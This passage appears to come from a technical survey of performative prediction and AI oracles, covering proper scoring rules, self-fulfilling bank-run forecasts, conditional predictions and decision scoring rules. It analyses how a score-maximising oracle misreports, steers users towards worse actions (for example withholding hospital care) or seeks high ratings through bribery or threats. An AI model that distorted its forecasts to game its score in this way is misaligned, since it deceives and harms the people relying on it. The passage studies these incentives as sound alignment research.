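If L is below 1, dividing the limit on the error by 1 − L gives a limit on how far the report can be from the fixed point. In the second row, this is 0.053/0.8 = 0.067, which is again exact. But this second limit becomes useless as L approaches 1. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a response function that rises almost as fast as the report and then levels off at 0.8. If the oracle reports p, the event's probability is 0.024 + 0.97p for p up to 0.8, and 0.8 for anything higher. The only honest report is 0.8, which has an expected Brier score of −0.16. A report of 0 has an expected score of −0.024, so the oracle reports 0. Its error is only 0.024, but the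 event's probability is now 0.024 instead of the 0.8 it would have been under the honest report, so a small error doesn't show that the oracle has had little effect on the world.

### The logarithmic score

For the logarithmic score, G′ is ln(p/(1 − p)) and G″ is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the error is at most α · p(1 − p) · |ln(p/(1 − p))|. This bound is largest for reports near 0.18 and 0.82, where it is about 0.22α, less than half the largest Brier error. Oesterheld and colleagues found that this bound is also reached for every α up to 0.5.

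With an honest report of 0.7, the two rules compare as follows.

| Influence α | Brier: report and true chance | Logarithmic: report and true chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.767 and 0.713 | 0.752 and 0.710 |
| 0.4 | 1 and 0.82 | 0.848 and 0.759 |

The logarithmic score also keeps the oracle from claiming certainty about an uncertain event, because a confident mistake would cost it an infinite amount.

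For rare events, however, a small absolute error can be serious. Suppose an oracle forecasts a bank run, which becomes more likely if people expect one. Let the honest report be 0.01 and α be 0.2. Under the Brier score, the oracle reports no risk at all, although the true chance is then 0.008. Under the logarithmic score, it reports about 0.0042 when the true chance is about 0.0088, so it understates the danger by about half. Oesterheld and colleagues measured this kind of error in log odds, where the change from 1% to 0.1% is large. Errors under the logarithmic score stayed high when the fixed point was close to 0 or 1, but they were finite, whereas errors under the Brier score would often have been infinite.

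### Rules built to shrink the error

The logarithmic score has smaller errors because it has more curvature for a given slope. A designer could reduce the error further by choosing a curve G whose ratio G′/G″ is small everywhere, such as an exponential. If G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, then G′ = e^(Kp) and G″ = Ke^(Kp), so the ratio is 1/K at every report. The error is then at most L/K, which can be made as small as the designer likes by raising K. With K = 20, α = 0.2 and an honest report of 0.7, the oracle reports 0.7125 and the true chance is 0.7025.

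This is the idea behind Theorem 5, which covers two outcomes and any known limit on the oracle's influence. (The value of K printed in the proof is half what it should be, which doubles the error but doesn't affect the theorem.)

However, the exponential rule penalises misreports very unevenly. The expected penalty for misreporting by a given amount is proportional to e^(Kq), where q is the oracle's belief. With K = 20, the penalty for overstating by 0.05 is about 28 times as large at a belief of two thirds as at one half, and nearly nine million times as large at 0.9 as at 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another. An AI model trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well where the penalties are large and badly elsewhere. The oracle also scores higher if the event happens, whatever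 it reports, so it always has a reason to make the event more likely.

Any other rule that keeps errors small must also have uneven penalties. If G′/G″ stays below 1/K, the slope G′ grows at a rate of at least K times its own size, so it grows at least exponentially. Theorem 6 gives the resulting lower limit on how uneven the penalties must be. If the event's probability can move as much as the report does (L = 1) and the designer wants errors below 0.001, the penalty for the same small misreport must vary by a factor of more than 10²⁰, even among beliefs between one quarter and three quarters.

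Uneven stakes don't help when there are three outcomes. Theorem 7 shows that for any given amount of influence, there is some level of error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. G can be pictured as a landscape over a triangle, where each point is one way of dividing probability among the three outcomes. Honest reports along the same contour line of this landscape earn the same expected score. With two outcomes, the oracle can move its report only uphill or downhill, and the designer can punish misreports by adding curvature in that direction. A third outcome lets the oracle also move its report along a contour.

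Relative to the slope, the landscape's curvature along a contour depends only on how tightly the contour bends, so a sideways report loses much score only where the contour bends sharply. Whatever the scoring rule, a contour that encloses a circle in the middle of the triangle can't bend tightly everywhere. The proof uses a stretch where the contour bends gently and constructs a response function under which sideways reports move the true probabilities uphill. The score lost by misreporting sideways and the score gained by moving uphill are both proportional to the slope, so a steeper landscape doesn't change which is larger.

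This proof establishes an error of only about 0.013L when L is small. The limit for the Brier score with three outcomes is about 0.82L, 64 times as large, so it remains an open question how much a better rule could improve on the Brier score.

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider adding a penalty term to the loss, a machine-learning technique that can bring the best-scoring choice closer to a stable one. This would defeat the purpose for an oracle, because the altered rule would no longer be proper.

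### A thousand random worlds

To see what errors are typical, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial worlds with five possible outcomes each. In each world they drew five random probability distributions, one for each outcome that the oracle might declare certain. If the oracle spread its report over several outcomes, the true distribution was a mixture of the matching distributions, weighted by the reported probabilities. They then used a computer to search for the report with the best Brier score and for the fixed point. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, which left 948.

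| Distance | Average | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the report to the true distribution | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| From the report to the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

An error of 0.1 could mean that the report puts the probability of one outcome about seven percentage points too high and another seven points too low. The general limit of 0.89L exceeded the actual error here by 0.40 on average. The more specific limit, which accounts for the report's position, exceeded it by only 0.06, but a user can apply that limit only after seeing the report.

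The fixed point's distance from an even spread over the five outcomes predicted the error somewhat better (correlation 0.41) than the strength of the oracle's influence did (0.31). This is consistent with the oracle's incentives. An oracle whose honest forecast is nearly even gets about the same score whichever outcome occurs, so it gains little by influencing the outcome.

These worlds give the oracle far more influence than most real forecasters have. If it switches from declaring one outcome certain to declaring another, it replaces the true distribution with an unrelated one, and nothing except its report affects what happens. The averages show that large errors don't require specially constructed examples, but they don't estimate how wrong a real oracle would be.

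### A rule that doesn't reward predictability

The oracle misreports because it scores better when events are predictable. A reader of an early online version of these results asked whether a rule could remove that advantage by making the best expected score the same at every probability. Such a rule can't be strictly proper, because the curve G would be flat and all reports would then score the same. The reader suspected this, and wondered whether scoring predictions in batches could avoid the problem.

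Boeken and colleagues, whose impossibility theorem concerns conditional predictions, later found a way to do this when the same report is followed by at least two independent outcomes. They score an estimate of the error itself. For a yes-or-no event with two outcomes, y₁ and y₂, their estimate for the Brier score simplifies to

(p − y₁)(p − y₂).

On average, each bracket equals p − q, where q is the event's probability after the report. Because the outcomes are independent, the product averages (p − q)². This is the Brier score's inaccuracy term without its unpredictability term, so an honest forecast of a coin toss does as well as one of a sunrise. An oracle that minimises it reports a fixed point if there is one. The objection about the flat curve doesn't apply, because it assumes a score based on a single outcome.

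The method works only for events that repeat under the same report. A company's survival through a given year can be observed only once. Two similar companies could serve as the repeated draws, but their survival may depend on a shared unknown factor, such as the state of the economy. Suppose this factor gives both companies a 0.6 or a 0.8 chance of survival, with equal probability. Then an honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.01, while an oracle that learned the correct chance and reported it would have no penalty. The score therefore rewards learning about the shared factor, which is useful, but it also rewards making that factor more predictable.

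### Paying a salary and auditing the forecaster

Chan's model also has a single outcome, but adds a fine for misreporting. The event has probability p₀ before the expert gives a forecast, and the forecast then changes that probability in one of two ways. Under "drift", the probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, as when predictions of inflation lead people to buy early. This is the linear response function from before, with p₀ as its fixed point. Under "reversion", a confident forecast pulls the probability towards one half, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home. An audit is more likely to uncover a misreport the further the forecast is from p₀, and an expert who is caught pays a fixed fine.

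Chan proves that unless p₀ is 0, 0.5 or 1, no strictly proper rule makes p₀ the best forecast under either kind of influence, however heavily it penalises misreports. The expected penalty grows at least approximately with the square of the misreport, while the benefit of influencing the event grows in direct proportion to it, so the benefit exceeds the penalty when the misreport is small enough.

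Audits can still make the misreport very small. If the expected fine is (k/2)(p − p₀)² and the expert faces drift and the Brier score, the best forecast is

p₀ + α(2p₀ − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α),

as long as the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. With p₀ = 0.7 and α = 0.2, this gives 0.767 without audits, 0.725 with k = 2 and 0.707 with k = 10.

Under drift, experts push their forecasts away from one half, and under reversion they push them towards it. Chan also numerically compared the Brier score, the logarithmic score and the spherical score, which is another strictly proper rule. Under reversion, forecasts stayed closer to p₀ with the Brier and spherical scores than with the logarithmic score. Under drift, none of the three was best for every p₀. So a designer who doesn't know how people will react can't easily tell which rule to choose.

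The rules that deter manipulation in this model pay the expert the same positive amount whatever happens. The expert then has no stake in the event and can earn more only by reporting p₀, which lowers the expected fine. For a human expert, this amounts to a salary with the threat of an audit, and only that threat gives the expert a reason to be honest.

Chan acknowledges that this assumes a lot. The auditor must be more likely to object the further a forecast is from p₀, so the auditor must already know something about p₀. In practice, a false forecast may look just as plausible as a true one. The expert must also know p₀ from the start, since a fixed salary doesn't reward the expert for finding it out. It is also unclear how to fine an algorithm.

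Chan also uses a different standard of honesty, treating every forecast other than p₀ as manipulation, even one that would be accurate once people had heard it. The two standards agree under drift, because p₀ is the fixed point, but not under reversion. If p₀ is 0.7 and the expert reports 0.7, the probability falls to 0.668. A report of about 0.675 would match the expert's belief after making it, but the audit would punish it.

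## Predictions that make themselves true

An oracle that ignores its own influence has no incentive to exaggerate a report to make an event more predictable. But people still read the report and act on it, so the event's probability still changes. Treutlein and Hudson describe the result as a game between two parts of the oracle. One part chooses the report that best fits the current belief, and the other updates the belief to account for the report. If the first part reports 0.6 and that report raises the event's probability to 0.65, the second part moves the belief to 0.65 and the first has to choose again. The game is in equilibrium only when the report equals the probability that results from it, which makes the report a fixed point. Such a report is honest, but it may help bring about an outcome nobody wants.

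### Whether a public forecast can be right

Economists studied this problem long before AI researchers did. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) asked whether a public prediction could still be correct after people believed it and acted on it. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election polls that year. A pollster who adjusts a forecast for the voters' reaction changes that reaction, which seems to start "a vicious circle". Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct forecast can still exist.

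For a yes-or-no event, we can see why by drawing the graph of the response function f with the diagonal line on which probability equals report. At a report of 0, the graph can't be below the diagonal, because no probability is negative. At a report of 1, it can't be above the diagonal, because no probability exceeds 1. If the graph has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal at some point, which is a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem extends this to any finite number of outcomes. There is exactly one fixed point if any change in the report moves the true probability by at most some constant fraction less than 1 of that change.

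In a passage quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, Simon argued that at least one election forecast will come true without changing the winner, but that others may change the winner and still come true.

Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and some voters like to back a winner. A forecast of 55% might lead to a vote of exactly 55%, and a forecast of 46% to exactly 46%. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the second would make the candidate lose.

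If the graph has a jump, there may be no fixed point at all. In the earlier Covid-19 example, policy makers impose distancing whenever the forecast of many cases exceeds one half, so the true probability drops from 1 to 0 there and skips over the diagonal. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give an abstract version of this case, in which a system that retrains after every forecast alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. If the policy makers reacted more gradually, so that the probability fell steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rose from 0.45 to 0.55, then 0.5 would be a correct forecast. (Separate forecasts for a world with distancing and a world without it would avoid the problem.)

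Even if individuals react smoothly, the whole economy may not. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of market exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction could fail to exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster used only a very narrow class of data.

In the summer of 2014, forecasters made a prediction of this self-defeating kind when they projected that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015. The figure turned out to be far too high, apparently partly because it alarmed governments into acting. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes a later account that calls the forecast a "call to arms" for the international response, though nobody can say how much of the response was due to it. The forecasters had also assumed that nobody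 would intervene further, so they weren't necessarily wrong about what would have happened in that case.

### Three honest forecasts of a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with several fixed points. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports p, the probability of a run is

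f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the honest reports. If the newspaper prints 0.1, most depositors stay calm and the bank probably survives. If it prints 0.9, they rush to withdraw and the bank probably suffers a run.

| Honest report | Expected Brier score | Slope of f there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 1.225 |
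| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.64 |

The reports of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally accurate and equally confident, so they tie. They also tie under the logarithmic score, which likewise treats "yes" and "no" alike. Neither rule gives the AI any reason to prefer the safe bank. (If it could also choose dishonest reports to raise its score, it would report a certain run, for an expected Brier score of −0.054.)

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point that lies between others scores worse than at least one of them. An oracle that compares scores will therefore never choose 0.6, but depending on the rule, it may choose either the lowest or the highest fixed point. The exponential rule from the previous section gives higher scores when the event happens, so the oracle would choose 0.9. A designer could reverse this by asking for the probability that the bank avoids a run.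 But the designer would have to know which outcome was better before asking each question, and the oracle would then have a stake in that outcome.

A consequence-blind oracle doesn't compare these scores, so something else has to determine which fixed point it reaches. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks. It publishes the same forecast for each, its staff count how often runs follow, and they retrain the AI to report that frequency. Each new report is then f of the previous one. Applying the formula repeatedly gives these reports:

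| Rounds of retraining | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |
| 15 | 0.100 | 0.898 |

The two columns have the same banks, depositors and training method. They differ only in the first forecast, which determines whether most of the banks escape a run. In theory, an AI that started at exactly 0.6 would stay there, but in practice random variation in the number of runs in the data would push it towards one of the other two.

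### What training settles on

Perdomo and colleagues study the same process for predictive models in general. In one of their examples, a bank charges higher interest to borrowers with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. They call a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data leaves it unchanged. For an oracle scored by a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are the fixed points.

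*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that stability is much easier to check than performative optimality. The newspaper's staff can test a report of 0.9 by publishing it and counting the runs. To check that it is performatively optimal, they would have to compare it with every other report, each under the conditions it would create. They could therefore confirm that 0.9 is honest without finding out that 0.1 would have been honest too.

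Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The loss must be curved enough to have a definite best model, its slope must change smoothly, and a small change in the model must cause only a small change in the data. For the Brier score, these conditions amount to requiring that the slope of f stay between -1 and 1. The bank-run example violates this for reports between 0.3 and about 0.77. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. With a linear loss, for example, it can alternate between two extremes forever, however weakly the model influences the data.

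Treutlein and Hudson examine a gentler method that changes the report in small steps. In the previous section's formula for how the expected score changes with the report, the term G′(p)f′(p) is the gain from influencing the event. A stop-gradient removes that term by treating the event's probability as fixed, which leaves

G″(p)(f(p) − p).

This always pushes the report towards f(p). If G″ is positive, the push is zero only at a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson prove that if the slope of f at a fixed point is below 1, small enough steps carry nearby reports to that point. In the bank-run example, the fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9 attract nearby reports and the one at 0.6 repels them, as with full retraining.

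Small steps can also reach a fixed point when full retraining fails to. In the gradual version of the Covid-19 example, f has a slope of −10 around the fixed point at 0.5. Full retraining overshoots, taking a report of 0.49 to 0.6, then to 0, then to 1. An oracle that moves only a tenth of the way to the retrained value each time goes from 0.49 to 0.501 and then to 0.4999. With more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove convergence only under a stricter limit on the oracle's influence.

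Developers may apply a stop-gradient without meaning to. When they train a predictor on recorded outcomes, the software usually calculates how the score would change with the report while holding the outcome fixed. On average, this gives the same update as the stop-gradient. Treutlein and Hudson warn that other common training methods don't have this effect. If a system learns by trying various reports and seeing which score best, it also learns from the effects of those reports, and it tends towards the performatively optimal report.

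Treutlein and Hudson obtain a similar result for "no-regret" learning, in which an oracle's average shortfall in score against a rival shrinks to zero. The rival knows the probability f(p) that follows from the oracle's report p, but not the outcome, and its own reports don't affect the outcome. Under the Brier score, the oracle's expected regret in each round is (p − f(p))², the square of its error. They prove that average regret vanishes if and only if average error does, provided that f is continuous and the scores stay within reasonable bounds. The reports need not converge. An oracle that switched between 0.1 and 0.9 forever would have no regret, because each report would be accurate when it was made.

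A market can approach a fixed point even if every trader tries to maximise its own score. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, people react to the average of the traders' reports, weighted by capital. A trader with 1% of the capital has 1% of a lone oracle's influence, and the limit on its error shrinks in proportion. With a hundred equal traders and the Brier score, each report in the bank-run example would be within 0.007 of the true probability. This assumes that the traders all know f and have reached an equilibrium, and Treutlein and Hudson don't prove that an equilibrium always exists. A single large trader could make the market's overall forecast inaccurate. Even without a large trader, the market could settle near 0.9.

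### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) imagines a company that builds a machine to predict everything as accurately as possible. The characters disagree about what it will do, and an intern worries that its answers will shape events. Stocks will rise if it predicts a rise and fall if it predicts a fall, so either answer would be correct and the machine must somehow choose between them. It might choose whichever future is easiest to predict. The story's example is George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face for ever, "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

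A mathematician in the story doubts that the machine makes choices. On this view, it only adjusts its outputs to look more like what it has observed, so it might never reach a self-fulfilling prophecy and could keep cycling between predictions. An economist then compares the machine to a prediction market, where a trader gains most from events that surprise everyone else, whereas a lone forecaster gains from a predictable world. Under a logarithmic market rule, a trader who raises the probability of a bank run from 0.01 to 0.99 and then causes the run earns ln 99, or about 4.6. Making the run certain when the market already puts it at 0.99 would earn only about 0.01. By the end of the story, a part of the machine has begun to plan strategically, and training preserves it because it also supplies useful predictions.

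Demski didn't fully endorse any of the characters, and meant the ending partly to show that none had got it right. But he agreed with the mathematician that most learning algorithms don't choose between fixed points, and often don't find one. The calculations above support only the first claim, since retraining never compares the fixed points 0.1 and 0.9 but reliably ends at one of them.

The intern's worry about markets has a real counterpart in the Black–Scholes formula for pricing stock options. According to a reader's comment on *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, option prices varied widely before the formula appeared, then moved fairly quickly towards the prices it gave. Belief in the formula was one cause, but traders could also profit by correcting prices that departed from it.

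### When the only honest answer is a disaster

As Armstrong warned, we usually can't tell in advance which predictions will be self-confirming, and he has argued that they can be arbitrarily bad. The equation f(p) = p requires only that the report match the probability it produces, whether the predicted outcome is harmless or catastrophic.

A small change to the bank example shows how bad this can be. Suppose the probability of a run is 0.05 + 0.95p. If the newspaper reports no risk, the probability is only 0.05, but the only fixed point is 1, where a run is certain. The slope is 0.95, so retraining meets all the conditions for convergence. Starting from 0, the AI reports 0.05 after one round, about 0.40 after ten and about 0.92 after fifty. No round raises the forecast by more than five percentage points, and each change looks like a sensible correction. An oracle that maximised its score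 would report 1 immediately. The newspaper can avoid the run only by not publishing an honest forecast.

Treutlein and Hudson accept that the safest oracle would predict only things it can't influence. Among oracles that can influence what they predict, they prefer one with a stop-gradient, because it reports its true belief and doesn't choose its fixed point to serve a goal. Suppose a question has a thousand self-consistent answers, and the best-scoring one is a catastrophe. An oracle that compares their scores will always choose the catastrophe, while one that is equally likely to settle on any of the answers will give that one once in a thousand times. Treutlein and Hudson add that even an oracle with a stop-gradient might influence events to find a fixed point, which could also have bad consequences.

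An oracle is unlikely to reach every fixed point equally often. In the original bank-run example, a starting report drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 leads to 0.1 with probability 0.6 and to 0.9 with probability 0.4. An AI trained on decades of data, in which runs are rare, would start well below 0.6 and help keep the banks safe. One trained on data from a panic might start at 0.7 and prolong it. Someone who wanted the banks to fail could get the newspaper to publish 0.7 once, after which honest retraining would move the reports to 0.9.

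Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such an oracle only for questions with a single, desirable fixed point. To recognise those questions, users would need to know a good deal about f, but in the paper's model only the oracle knows f.

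## Predictions used to choose between actions

A single forecast of a bank run can be honest and still help cause the run, because people act on it. The user could instead ask for conditional predictions, with a separate forecast for each action she might take. In the Covid-19 example, where no single forecast could be right, an oracle can predict few cases with social distancing and many without it, and both predictions hold whichever policy makers choose. Climate scientists already do this when they project temperatures for several scenarios of future pollution. A counterfactual oracle gives only one conditional prediction, for the case where people act without its answer.

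### When conditioning removes the influence

Asking about each action separately removes the report's influence on the outcome only if that influence runs entirely through the action. Suppose a forecast of few cases under distancing makes people careless about the rules. The forecast then changes the number of cases it is meant to predict, even after policy makers have ordered distancing. A similar problem arises if the user chooses partly on private information about the outcome, because what her choice reveals then depends on the report. Boeken and colleagues prove that a designer who knows only which variables can affect which others can't relax the condition that the report's influence runs entirely through the action. If the report has another route to the outcome, some worlds that fit the designer's knowledge have no correct conditional prediction.

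The list of actions must also be detailed enough. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't say what she would order. The oracle can still influence her choice of dish, for instance by predicting that she won't enjoy the meal, so that she orders something cheap. Describing the actions in more detail leaves less room for this influence but makes the list very long.

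### The forecast nobody can check

Even with a perfect list, the user sees the result of only one action. Boeken and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an example adapted from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Action 0 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 1 with probability 0.25. The user takes the action that the oracle rates more likely to succeed, and scores the oracle's forecast for that action by the Brier rule.

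If the oracle reports honestly, she takes action 0 and the oracle's expected score is −0.25. If it reports 0.2 for action 0 and the honest 0.25 for action 1, she takes action 1 and its expected score is −0.19. The false report halves her chance of success but raises the oracle's score, because the outcome of action 1 is easier to predict. Only the report about action 0 is false, and she never tries that action, so she never finds out that the report was wrong.

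In one respect this is worse than the distortion of unconditional reports, where the oracle's error was limited because it had to give up some accuracy to influence the event. Nobody scores the false report here, so its error has no such limit, and the oracle could just as well have reported 0 for action 0.

Under the Brier score, the oracle's expected score is highest when the user takes the action whose chance of success is furthest from one half. This is sometimes also the best action for the user. If two actions succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the first is better for both. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, the oracle expects a higher score from the second, so it steers the user towards an action that will almost certainly fail.

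Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the hospital asks for a single forecast, the best-scoring answer is exactly 70%, which is just low enough that the hospital withholds the extra care. Conditional predictions don't help these patients if the oracle maximises its score. It reports a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a higher chance with it, so the hospital again withholds it. Under the Brier score, the oracle's expected score is −0.09 if it does this and −0.16 if it tells the truth.

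A consequence-blind oracle would instead treat the hospital's choice as already settled and report honestly about every option it thought the hospital might take. The following repairs are for oracles that do consider how their reports affect the choice.

### Why a better scoring rule isn't enough

Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem extends beyond the Brier score. If the user always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that she takes the action that is best.

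In 2025, Boeken and colleagues proved a broader result that doesn't assume the user picks the best-looking action. It applies when the report influences the outcome only through the action. It covers users who always give every action some chance of being chosen and users whose choice the report fully determines. In both cases, an ordinary scoring rule fails if it gives some honest forecast a lower expected score than a wrong forecast of an easier event, as every familiar strictly proper rule does.

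Failure here means the oracle may misreport even about the action the user takes. Suppose a funder is choosing between project A, which would succeed with probability 0.5, and project B, which would succeed with probability 0.95. She funds B only if its forecast is 0.8 or lower, because she thinks a surer project can find money elsewhere. If the oracle reports honestly, she funds A and its expected Brier score is −0.25. If it reports 0.8 for B, she funds B and its expected score rises to −0.07. The proof relies on a self-defeating pattern like this one, in which an accurate report leads the user to choose the action whose outcome is harder to predict.

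The theorem shows that no ordinary scoring rule works for every way a user might respond. A rule could still work if she commits to a particular way of deciding, or if the score depends on more than one forecast and one outcome.

### Choosing at random

Randomizing the user's choice isn't enough by itself to make honesty the oracle's best strategy. In the example with action 0 and action 1, if the user takes the better-looking action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, an honest report has an expected score of −0.244. Reporting 0.2 for action 0 still does better, at −0.203.

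In 2011, Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, showed that the user can repair this by dividing the score by the probability with which she took the action. An action with a 0.1 chance then counts ten times as much when she takes it. In expectation, the probability and the division cancel:

Σ d(a) · S(p(a), q(a)) / d(a) = Σ S(p(a), q(a)).

Here d(a) is the chance that she takes action a, p(a) is the oracle's report for that action, and q(a) is the oracle's belief. The right-hand side no longer contains d, so the oracle gains nothing by changing her choice, and it maximizes its expected score by reporting p(a) = q(a) for each action. In the example, honest reporting now has an expected score of −0.25 − 0.19 = −0.44, compared with −0.53 for understating p(0).

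Chen and colleagues prove that the user can give strict incentives for honesty about every action only if her decision rule leaves each action some chance of being chosen. She will therefore sometimes take an action that she knows is bad. As the smallest of these chances approaches zero, the most that she might have to pay grows without limit.

The requirement that every action have some chance of being taken is especially hard to meet when an oracle forecasts catastrophes. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action just because a random draw selected it, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. If the oracle expects them to back out, it can again lie about that action without risking a penalty. Very small probabilities also require very large amounts of training data, since the oracle learns about an action only when somebody takes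 it.

Chen and colleagues designed their method for decision markets, in which experts get paid for improving on the current forecast. In their example, a manager will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market's current forecast is 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%, and so can earn money only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore reports a probability below 70% for B. Experts in such a market have a motive to steer the decision toward the action whose forecast they can improve, which may not be the action with the most predictable outcome.

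### Paying the oracle by results

The user could instead reward the oracle for how well things turn out. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result, after which the user takes that action. They prove that, apart from some edge cases, every scheme that rewards an honest recommendation amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the user's project.

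In a simple scheme of this kind, the oracle reports an expected value m for its recommended action and receives m shares. Each share pays y, which is 1 if the action succeeds and 0 if it fails. The shares cost m²/2 in total, with each additional share costing more than the last. If the oracle assigns the action a probability q of success, its expected profit is mq − m²/2, which is highest at m = q, so it reports the chance of success honestly. Its expected profit is then q²/2, which rises with q, so it also has an incentive to recommend the better action. The expected profit is 0.125 for action 0 and about 0.031 for action 1.

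This works because the scheme isn't neutral between success and failure, so Othman and Sandholm's theorem doesn't apply. But Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if the scheme has to work whatever the expert believes, the user can't strictly reward honesty about anything except the recommendation and its expected value. She can't do so for reports of how risky the action is or how probable a particular result is, because any such reward would favour actions that are easy to predict in that respect. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten results with equal probability, and another action is certain to lead to a bad one. Under a version of the Brier score that gives a perfect forecast 1, an honest expert earns 1 by recommending the bad action and 0.1 by recommending the best.

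Boeken and colleagues found a way for the user to learn more when she knows that any two actions differ in expected value by more than Δ. She rewards the oracle with the value of the result, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus Δ times a strictly proper score on the same scale. The score adds too little to make a worse action worthwhile, but enough to make the oracle report the full distribution for the best one. In the two-action example, with Δ = 0.2, the oracle's expected reward is 0.65 if it is honest and about 0.41 if it steers the user to action 1.

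If the decision maker overestimates the gap between the actions' expected values, the oracle may steer her toward the worse action. Suppose one action yields 0 or 1 with equal chances and another always yields 0.47, so the real gap is 0.03. With Δ = 0.2, the oracle expects a score of 0.65 if she takes the first action and 0.67 if she takes the second, so it makes the second look better. When two actions might be almost equally good, she has to set Δ close to zero, which almost eliminates the oracle's incentive to be honest about the details.

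Hudson's main objection to payment by results is that the user must put a value on outcomes, which is one of the hardest parts of aligning an AI system. In an online discussion of Hudson's design, a critic replied that the user doesn't need to write her values down in advance. She can wait and rate the one outcome that occurs, which seems easier than comparing distributions of possible outcomes. But then the oracle has a reason to recommend actions after which she will give a high rating, whether or not she is better off. It might get that rating through bribery or threats, or by changing what she wants.

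Raising the payments doesn't solve this. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, separates an adviser's interest in the decision from its influence over its own evaluation. The adviser still does best by reporting honestly if the payment it would lose by misreporting exceeds D + 2Lε, where D is its stake in the decision, L measures how much its pay depends on the evaluation, and ε measures how far its report can shift that evaluation. With a loss of 0.05 from misreporting, a stake of 0.2 and no influence over the evaluation, multiplying the payments by five is enough. But if L is 1 and ε is 0.03, 2Lε is 0.06, which already exceeds the loss of 0.05. Raising the payments multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so no multiple satisfies the condition.

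### Scoring only the error

The user can avoid judging outcomes if several independent outcomes follow the same report. Boeken and colleagues' estimate of the oracle's error needs two outcomes for a single forecast, and it also works for conditional predictions. For each action, the user squares the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, then subtracts the part of that square that chance would produce. If the oracle forecasts that 0.3 of patients will recover under a treatment and 4 out of 10 do, the penalty is 0.1² − (0.4 × 0.6)/9, or about −0.017. A single penalty can be negative, but on average it equals the squared error.

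An honest forecast has an expected penalty of zero for easy and hard actions alike, so the oracle no longer gains by steering, but it doesn't lose either. It can still understate action 0, report honestly on action 1 and expect a penalty of zero. Whether the user takes the better action then depends on how the oracle breaks ties. The user can make the oracle strictly prefer honesty by ensuring that every action is tried at least twice. A hospital that treats many similar patients could do this, but only by giving some of them the treatment that looks worse.

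### Setting a higher bar

In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study whether a user can decide well even when an AI's reports are dishonest. In their model, an AI agent reports the probability that its proposed action will succeed. It earns a strictly proper score for the report and also benefits if the user approves the action. The user wants to approve every action whose true chance of success is above a break-even level.

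Suppose the agent is scored with the Brier score, the user breaks even on actions with a 0.4 chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent on the same scale as the score. The agent will exaggerate by up to 0.3 to get approval, since 0.3² = 0.09. If the user approves every report of 0.4 or more, she will approve actions with a chance as low as 0.1. If she sets the threshold at 0.7 instead, an agent that believes the chance is 0.45 will report 0.7, but one that believes it is 0.35 will not. She then approves exactly the actions to which the agent assigns a chance of 0.4 or more, as she would if she knew its beliefs.

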